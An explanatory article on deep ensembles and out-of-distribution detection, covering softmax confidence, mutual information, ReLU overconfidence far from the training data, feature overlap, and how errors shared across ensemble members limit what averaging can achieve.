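# Deep Ensembles on Out-of-Distribution Inputs, and Why Averaging Can Fail in Low-Dimensional Representations

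## What is a deep ensemble, and how does it express uncertainty?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one architecture and one training set but start from different random weights. Each network, or member, computes its own class probabilities for an input, and the ensemble's prediction is their average. Engineers had long averaged networks to gain accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using the same method to measure how uncertain a prediction is. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still uses it as the reference point for rating other methods.

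Uncertainty matters most when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A handwritten-digit classifier must choose one of ten digits, even when given a drawing of a shoe. Google PAIR's interactive explainer, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, describes an unwanted result in which the model labels the shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. If several networks are each confident but choose different digits, their average prediction has low confidence in every digit, which can serve as a warning.

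### From an input to a probability

Most of a neural classifier is an encoder, a succession of layers that turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, into a vector $z$ of $H$ numbers. These numbers are the activations of the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer of the network. The vector $z$ is the network's representation of the input, and $H$ is the layer's width. After the encoder comes a single linear layer, which holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each of the $K$ classes and computes a score, or logit, $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

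$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot z + b_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the $K$ probabilities sum to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write the classifier in the same form, with the bias included in $z$.

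The linear layer's only input is $z$, so two images with the same representation get the same probabilities from that network, however different they look.

### Two reasons to be uncertain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. In experiments, the sources are usually two public datasets. For example, researchers train a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then test it on letters or pictures of clothing.

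Uncertainty can also be appropriate for an ordinary input. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a handwritten figure somewhere between a 1 and a 7. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data could reduce it. For example, a network trained only on digits should be uncertain about an item of clothing.

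The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the modeller chooses to measure. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high, but it falls once the modeller adds the location. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the division a modelling convention, not a property of the data. It is still useful for deciding whether to collect more data. More examples of clothing would reduce the model's uncertainty about clothing, but more smudged digits that could be either 1 or 7 would leave the smudges just as ambiguous.

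### The 2016 recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues designed their method to require few changes to ordinary training. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Pick an architecture that outputs a probability distribution, and pick the number of members $M$. The recommended default is five.
2. Draw separate random starting weights for each member.
3. Train every member on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each, with a proper scoring rule as the loss. The members do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
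4. For a new input, run all $M$ members and average their probabilities:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

A scoring rule grades a predicted distribution against the actual outcome. It is proper if the true distribution has a better expected score than any other prediction. Suppose that 70% of the digits with a certain shape are 1s and the rest are 7s. Under a proper rule, the best prediction for that shape is 0.7 for 1 and 0.3 for 7, and a more confident prediction scores worse on average. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is proper, and so is the Brier score, which sums squared errors over the classes. Training with a proper rule therefore teaches a single ensemble member to represent aleatoric uncertainty. But the expected score is taken over the distribution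 that produced the training data, so the rule does not directly constrain the network's output for an input outside that distribution, such as an image of a shoe.

The original recipe had a further, optional ingredient. During training, each member also sees adversarial examples, copies of the training inputs with a small change in a direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

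Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the member's weights, $y$ the correct label, and $\epsilon$ about 1% of the input's range. The member minimises its loss on both versions, which smooths its predictions around the training points. This improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed digits, it helped a single network, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Later accounts generally drop this step. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) defines a deep ensemble as several models with the same architecture and training data that differ only in their random training seeds.

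Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data. Neural networks have many different solutions that fit it, and random starting weights and random shuffling were enough to lead the members to different ones. Ensembles of decision trees often use bagging, in which each tree trains on a random resample of the data. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse.

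This choice limits what the ensemble can measure. Epistemic uncertainty arises partly because a different sample of training data would have produced a different model, and partly because another training run on the same sample would have too. Jain and Bates show that a deep ensemble captures the variation between runs. In their experiments this was the larger source of uncertainty, which they offer as an explanation of why the method works as well as it does. An ensemble of five members needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single model.

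### Scores computed from an ensemble

To turn the members' outputs into a warning, one needs a single number that rises with uncertainty. The simplest is based on the maximum averaged probability, $\max_k \bar p_k$, with the sign reversed so that a low maximum means high uncertainty. Another is the entropy of the average,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its largest value, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. Both scores use only the average, and both are available for a single network too.

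Mutual information also uses the individual members. It is the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

The subtracted term is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, comes only from differences between the members, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. If all members give the same distribution, the two terms are equal and $I$ is zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member and the average, which gives exactly $M$ times the mutual information $I$. Some researchers use the variance of the members' probabilities instead.

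An example with five members and two classes, A and B, shows why the subtraction matters. In the first case, every member gives A a probability of 0.5. In the second, three members give A a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. Entropies are computed with natural logarithms, so the largest possible value for two classes is 0.693.

| Members' probabilities for A | Average for A | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
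|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |

The averages are close and their entropies are even closer, but the mutual information goes from zero to nearly its maximum. Five members that each give A a probability of 0.598 would produce exactly the same average as the split ensemble, with zero mutual information. Heiss and colleagues compare the situation to consulting several doctors. The doctors may all be too uncertain to make a diagnosis, or they may give directly contradictory ones, and a patient should interpret these two outcomes differently.

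The recipe averages probabilities rather than logits. Averaging the split ensemble's logits would give A a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.60, so the prediction would express less uncertainty.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows the same contrast in trained networks with a small experiment.

Five networks learned to label points on a line as 0 or 1. Some regions of the training data contained both labels, and one interval had no training data. The entropy of the networks' average prediction was high in both kinds of region. Mutual information was high in the empty interval, where the networks' predictions diverged.

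*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes the desired behaviour of an ensemble as agreement about ambiguous inputs and growing disagreement as inputs move away from the training data. Nothing in the deep ensemble method enforces this. According to Google PAIR, networks make different predictions far from the data because training places few constraints on them there. This is a reason to expect disagreement, but not a guarantee. If all five members give A a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a shoe, the average is 0.99, its entropy is 0.056 and the mutual information is zero, so none of the scores in this section would flag the picture as unusual.

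Mutual information can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it measures conflict more than ignorance. If five members all assign 0.5 to each of two classes, their mutual information is zero, however unfamiliar the image is. The entropy of their average prediction would flag that image, but it would also flag the ambiguous digit.

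### How to grade a score

The usual measure of how well a score separates OOD inputs from familiar ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, as the alarm threshold changes. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. If two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.5 and two OOD images score 0.4 and 0.7, the OOD image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

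AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so it can be high even when the probabilities are badly wrong. It also doesn't determine the threshold that a working system needs.

### Handing over to a person

The practical purpose of these uncertainty estimates is to let a classifier abstain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest accepting a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, and otherwise turning to a human or a simpler model. In breast screening, such a rule could reduce radiologists' work. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports a retrospective study of more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms. Software decided the cases where its confidence was high, and radiologists read the others twice. The radiologists' workload fell by 38%, with rates of cancer detection and recall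 comparable to standard practice. The software measured uncertainty as the entropy of an averaged malignancy score, according to Healthcare in Europe.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a handover rule on data from another source. The ensemble's five members all started from the same pretrained encoder, so they differed less than members in the 2016 recipe. An image went to a radiologist if its mutual information exceeded a cutoff, or if the averaged probability of cancer was neither clearly low nor clearly high. The researchers set the cutoff so that 80% of a held-out set of familiar images would pass. This gave a cutoff of about 0.01, far below the 0.618 of the split ensemble above, which means that the members agreed closely on most familiar images.

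The rule sent 31% of familiar images to a radiologist, compared with 63% of the 614 images from an outside dataset. A stricter version, which the researchers had designated in advance for this test, sent 83.7% of the outside images. The ensemble was therefore more uncertain on the outside data, but the predictions it kept were also less reliable. Under the 80% rule, about 95% of the familiar images with a biopsy recommendation were malignant, compared with 62% of the outside ones. Part of that drop reflects the smaller share of cancers in the outside dataset, 38% against 71%. But the ensemble also ranked malignant images above benign ones less accurately, with AUROC falling from 0.94 to 0.79, and the handover rule did not make up for this decline.

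## Why is a single network confident on inputs unlike its training data?

An ensemble's prediction for an unfamiliar input depends on each member's prediction. There are two main explanations for a single network's misplaced confidence on such inputs. In extrapolation, the differences between logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. In feature overlap, the encoder gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same representation as a familiar one. Extrapolation is supported by a proof, but experiments on images suggest that overlap is often the larger cause.

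### Confidence along a ray

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a broad class of networks and almost any input, multiplying the input by a large enough number makes the network assign a probability close to 1 to some class.

The proof starts from the activation function. ReLU, the commonest choice when the paper appeared, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given input, each hidden unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and so is the whole chain from input to logits. The network thus divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions. Within one region the logit of class $k$ is

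$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

with a vector $v_k$ and a constant $a_k$ that belong to that region. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling all preserve this form.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$ in that last region. Its probability there is

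$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} \exp\big(\alpha\,(v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x + a_l - a_{k^*}\big)}.$$

Each $(v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x$ is negative, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits in the last region is $0.1\alpha - 2$. At $\alpha = 40$ the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at $\alpha = 70$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 120$.

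This argument doesn't depend on the training data. The winning class depends on the weights, so two networks may become certain of different classes along the same ray, and averaging them lowers the confidence only when this happens. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the problem to using a single set of weights without accounting for uncertainty about them.

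The theorem requires that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ within a region. If the two leading classes had identical slopes, the gap between their logits would stay constant, and they could split the probability however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues think classes hardly ever share a vector in a normally trained network. It can happen, for example, if every penultimate unit is off in the last region, which leaves only the constant biases as logits. The theorem also covers almost every direction, not all of them. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the exception with a one-dimensional network in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, though ordinary training does nothing to produce such ties.

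The proof also requires a piecewise linear activation function, so it does not automatically extend to smooth functions such as GELU, which resembles a rounded ReLU. But Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network in *Exactness at Inference* and found that its error still grew without limit on both sides of the training data, although the shape of a single GELU unit suggests growth on only one side.

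Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, but this does not change the limit. With $T = 10$, the gap in the example becomes $0.01\alpha - 0.2$, which still grows without bound. The network now reaches 99.3% confidence at $\alpha = 520$ instead of $\alpha = 70$. Rejecting low-confidence predictions also fails, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

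Changing the architecture can reduce this overconfidence. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training points $x_l$. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities nearly uniform. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

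In theory, layer normalisation also removes the unlimited growth. It is a standard part of transformers that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded at any distance from the data. The theorem covers infinitely wide networks trained for regression, and they supported it with experiments on small networks and one-dimensional problems. For a classifier, bounded logits would keep confidence from tending to 1, but it could still be high.

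### From rays to images

Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1. Multiplying an image by a large factor takes it outside this range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues generated images of random noise and searched for the smallest factor at which a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then moved the scaled images back into the permitted range. More than 98% of them still received over 95% confidence from every ordinary network. The theorem does not explain this result, because moving an image back generally takes it off the ray, but the result does show that valid images can produce the same overconfidence.

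Training networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs has had mixed results. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This raised the median factor from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Vernekar and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in the plane and penalised confidence on points just outside the clusters. The network was still very confident about many points further away. Adding a "reject" class for the surrounding points worked better, but such a class isn't guaranteed to cover the whole outer region.

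Noise is an unusual input, and overconfidence is less severe on real photographs or drawings. With standard training, the MNIST network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits and 65.4% on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. That is still far too high for a digit classifier given pictures of clothes, but confidence separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 97.2%. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.0% on the house numbers of SVHN, with an AUROC of 85.0%. The argument about rays does not explain why confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images.

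### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues explain the drop by looking at the penultimate layer. They define a "valid OOD region" as the set of representations that are more uncertain than a chosen share of the training data, say 95%. Softmax uncertainty identifies an input as OOD only if its representation falls in this region. With two classes and opposite weight vectors, the region is a slab that extends to either side of the decision boundary, where the classes are equally likely. A representation farther from the boundary than the training clusters gets even higher confidence than the training data.

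A score based on feature density fits a probability distribution to the training representations and flags any representation that is improbable under it, however far that representation is from the decision boundary. Its valid region is therefore much larger than that of softmax confidence. Extrapolation is harmful in the part of the space that only the density score flags, because the network is confident there about inputs unlike its training data.

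How much room the softmax leaves for OOD inputs depends on the directions of the class weight vectors $w_k$. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss is smallest when these vectors have equal length and spread out evenly, with each class forming a tight cluster along its own vector. The angle between them follows from a short calculation. If $K$ vectors of length $c$ are evenly spread, they sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine. Expanding the squared length of the sum gives

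$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{k} w_k\Big\|^2 = Kc^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, the weight vectors point in opposite directions. With three they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten about 96 degrees. This arrangement needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need a penultimate layer of at least nine units. Most networks have many more. Pearce and colleagues found weight vectors of similar length, small biases and cosines close to the predicted value in trained networks ranging from a small LeNet to a thousand-class ImageNet classifier. The main exception was that related classes, such as breeds of dog, had somewhat similar vectors.

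One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the final weights matters, using a LeNet with 16 penultimate units trained on three MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data. In some runs, the final weights were frozen in a chosen arrangement and only the rest of the network was trained. The "sandwich" arrangement, for example, places one class between two opposite ones.

| Final-layer weights | Test accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
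|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Frozen, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
| Frozen, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Frozen, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |
| Frozen, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |

The accuracies are almost identical, but the AUROC differs by nearly 30 points. Checking only the accuracy would not reveal that the network had lost much of its ability to separate clothes from digits. The experiment is small, with three runs of one architecture on one pair of datasets. Freezing the final weights also changes what the encoder learns, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the last layer's geometry.

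A large valid region is of no use unless OOD inputs actually land in it. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to a filtering effect. Training rewards the encoder for features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its activations tend to be weaker and to form an unusual pattern. The effect on confidence becomes visible when one writes a logit in terms of lengths and an angle:

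$$w_k \cdot z = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

Shortening $z$ brings all the logits closer together, just as a higher temperature does. For example, suppose there are three evenly spread classes and the representation points along the first weight vector. If $\|w\|\,\|z\| = 4$, the logits are 4, −2 and −2, and the first class gets a probability of 99.5%. If the representation is a quarter as long, the probability is 69%. Turning $z$ away from the nearest class vector also lowers the confidence when the classes are evenly spread, but it may not when they are arranged differently. In a wide layer, $z$ can also turn toward directions perpendicular to all the class vectors, which contribute nothing to any logit.

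The activations in a LeNet with 64 penultimate units fit this account. Six example digits had representations with lengths between 8.1 and 10.0, and the network was essentially 100% confident about each. Four items of clothing had lengths between 1.3 and 3.9, with confidences between 56% and 99.4%. When the datasets swapped roles, one of the four digits had a length of 5.8, well within the range for clothing, and the network was fully confident about it. The filter therefore tends to hold but has many exceptions.

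Pearce and colleagues also tested the filter on a much wider range of inputs. They shrank MNIST to black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels, trained a network on them, and drew about 100 million images at random from all possible ones. The images with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable traces of digits. A random sample gives little evidence about what a deliberate search could find, so the filter may be weaker than this result suggests. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images step by step to raise their MNIST network's confidence, the average reached 100% on pictures with no visible resemblance to a digit. The AUROC on those pictures was 3.1%, so the network was almost always more confident about the noise than about real digits.

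Pearce and colleagues' account applies better to unfamiliar images that nobody designed to fool the network. They add that plots of two-dimensional problems exaggerate the importance of extrapolation for images.

### Extrapolation or overlap?

To find out which failure is more common, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 512 penultimate units, on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They compared softmax entropy with a density score fitted to the same representations. They counted the density score's improvement over entropy as the loss from extrapolation, and attributed the remaining gap to 100% to overlap between the representations of training and OOD inputs.

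| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation. This was true for the three colour datasets, by a wide margin for CIFAR-100, but extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple greyscale datasets.

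The column of losses for extrapolation also includes cases in which ordinary training images are ambiguous and rightly get low confidence, which makes OOD images harder to pick out. The column for overlap includes every failure of the density score, whatever its cause. Pearce and colleagues chose the density score's settings by its AUROC, which requires OOD examples, so 92.6% is probably higher than one could expect on unknown inputs. Still, the result leaves limited room for gains from correcting extrapolation alone.

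A network can make very confident mistakes when its representations of unfamiliar inputs overlap with those of a training class. When Pearce and colleagues included ankle boots among the Fashion-MNIST training classes, the network consistently placed handwritten digits in the same region of representation space as ankle boots and classified them as boots with high confidence.

If a digit and a boot have the same representation, no score computed from that representation can distinguish them, not even a density. Partial overlap also limits the AUROC. If a fifth of the OOD inputs have representations with exactly the same distribution as those of familiar inputs, no such score can do better than chance on that fifth, so its AUROC is at most $0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%$. A better score has to use something else, such as an earlier layer or another network with a different representation.

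Better features can also reduce the overlap itself. Pearce and colleagues repeated the diagnosis with an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one of five smaller datasets. The mean AUROC rose to 99.5% for entropy and reached 100.0% for density. This was an easy test, though, because the five datasets were satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean plants, which have little in common.

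### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither confidence scores nor feature scores directly measure whether an input came from a different source. A confidence score measures how unsure a network is about which of its classes to choose, and a feature score measures how far an input's representation lies from those of the training data. Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

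The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When these photographs were the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other kinds of object, was the OOD data, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues measured the opposite error in 14 ImageNet models, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, this threshold also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images.

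Scores based on a network's features can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A score based on the distance to the nearest class cluster had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the representations of cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the representations of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector can't be trained this way because the OOD data are unknown in advance. Even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

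The oracle also shows that the representation often contains the necessary information, but only in a few directions, while a distance score gives weight to many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the useful directions, the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have selected them beforehand. The ResNet18 diagnosis could not separate this problem from overlap, so some of the 7.4 points that Pearce and colleagues attribute to overlap may come from information that was present but that their density score could not use.

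Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with another signal, the change in a network's representation when some of its components are disabled. Across 19 test settings, a classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such labels matched it. The paper also shows that a faulty benchmark can cause a poor result. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on a set of documents, far worse than chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%.

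Li and colleagues also apply their objection to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that as the amount of familiar data grows, the range of plausible weights shrinks until no epistemic uncertainty remains, even though there are just as many unfamiliar inputs as before. To demonstrate this, they kept the encoder of a ResNet-18 fixed and modelled uncertainty only in a final linear layer with three classes. As they added training data, OOD detection performance fell towards that of a single network.

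This is a fair objection to defining unfamiliarity as epistemic uncertainty. It is less decisive against deep ensembles, because each member learns its own encoder. Unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would make the members' predictions agree on cats and dogs, but would not determine what each member predicts for an aeroplane.

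## How does averaging shrink the region of high confidence?

A network's high-confidence region is the set of inputs for which it gives one class a probability above a chosen threshold. This region can reach far beyond the training data. An ensemble's region is usually smaller, because an input stays in it only if the members largely agree on the class. The region shrinks less when separately trained networks often make the same confident mistakes.

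### How closely the members must agree

Suppose that the average of $M$ members gives a class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. Take any one member, and let $p$ be its own probability for that class. None of the other $M-1$ members can give the class more than 1, so

$$1-\epsilon \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; \frac{p + (M-1)}{M}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p \ge 1 - M\epsilon.$$

With five members and a threshold of 95%, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and every member must give the class a probability of at least 0.75. If one member gives it 0.74 and the other four give it 1, the average is 0.948, just below the threshold.

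The same result can be put in terms of regions. Let $R_m(t)$ be the set of inputs to which member $m$ gives the class a probability of at least $t$, and $\bar R(t)$ the corresponding set for the average. Then

$$\bigcap_{m=1}^{M} R_m(1-\epsilon) \;\subseteq\; \bar R(1-\epsilon) \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{m=1}^{M} R_m(1-M\epsilon).$$

The ensemble's high-confidence region therefore lies between a strict and a lenient version of the region where every member is confident of the same class. It can contain inputs for which one member's confidence is below the threshold. For example, if one member gives a class 0.93 and the other four give it 0.99, the average is 0.978, which is above the 95% threshold.

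The bound weakens as the ensemble grows. With 20 members and a threshold of 95%, the lower bound on any single member's probability is zero, because the average still reaches 95% if 19 members give the class a probability of 1 and the last gives it 0. For large ensembles, it is more useful to limit the share of members that can give the class a low probability. The members' shortfalls from certainty, $1-p^{(m)}$, average at most $\epsilon$, so at most a share $\epsilon/t$ of the members can have a shortfall of $t$ or more. At the 95% threshold, at most a tenth of the members can give the class a probability of 0.5 or less, regardless of ensemble size.

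A low threshold also weakens the bound. At 50%, the bound is uninformative even for two members, since one could be certain of the class while the other gives it zero probability.

The argument depends on averaging probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) averages the members' logits or features instead, so the bound does not apply to its method. For example, if four of five members favour class B over class A by 5 logits and the fifth favours A by 40, the average gap is 4 logits in favour of A. This gives A a probability of 98.2%, although four members give it less than 1%. Averaging the probabilities would give A only 21%.

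### Independent and shared mistakes

The bound limits where the ensemble can be confident, but it doesn't determine how many OOD inputs lie there. Suppose each of five members gives class A a probability of at least 0.75 on 30% of OOD inputs. If the members' mistakes were independent, all five would reach 0.75 together on a fraction $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$ of OOD inputs. The average could then reach 0.95 for class A on at most about 0.24% of them.

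Suppose instead that every member is confident of A on the same 10% of OOD inputs. Adding members cannot remove these inputs from the ensemble's high-confidence region. To keep its total at 30%, each member is also confident of A on two ninths of the remaining inputs, independently of the other members. The share of inputs on which all $M$ members are confident is then $0.1 + 0.9\,(2/9)^M$.

| Members | All confident, independent mistakes | All confident, 10% shared by every member |
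|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

In the last column, the share is close to its floor with three members and barely changes between five and ten. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five members are common in practice and that returns diminish beyond that number. A floor like this may be one reason, though returns would diminish somewhat without it.

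One might expect independent random seeds to produce independent mistakes, but they don't. Let $q(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs that produce a network confident of A on the input $x$. For that one input, the members really are independent draws, and the chance that all $M$ of them are confident is $q(x)^M$. Averaged over OOD inputs, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[q(x)^M\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}_x[q(x)]\big)^M,$$

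and for two or more members the two sides are equal only if $q(x)$ is the same for every input. Some inputs are more misleading than others. If 99% of training runs would lead to a confident mistake on a certain drawing, five members all make that mistake with a probability of 95%. The figure of 0.24% is therefore the best average result that random seeds alone can produce when each member is confident on 30% of the inputs. Doing better would require members that somehow avoid each other's mistakes.

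Confident networks share mistakes on familiar data. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) compared two GoogLeNets, an early deep image classifier, that differed only in their random numbers. Among the 5,000 ImageNet validation images with the highest confidence, the networks gave the same wrong class to 43 and different classes to only 2. Averaging their predictions reduced errors on low-confidence images but made no difference on high-confidence ones.

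The amount of sharing depends on how similarly the networks were trained. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image classifiers, mostly with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly. This count was lowest for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, as the members of a deep ensemble do. It rose when the networks also differed in training settings, and rose further with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. Combining a standard network with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%.

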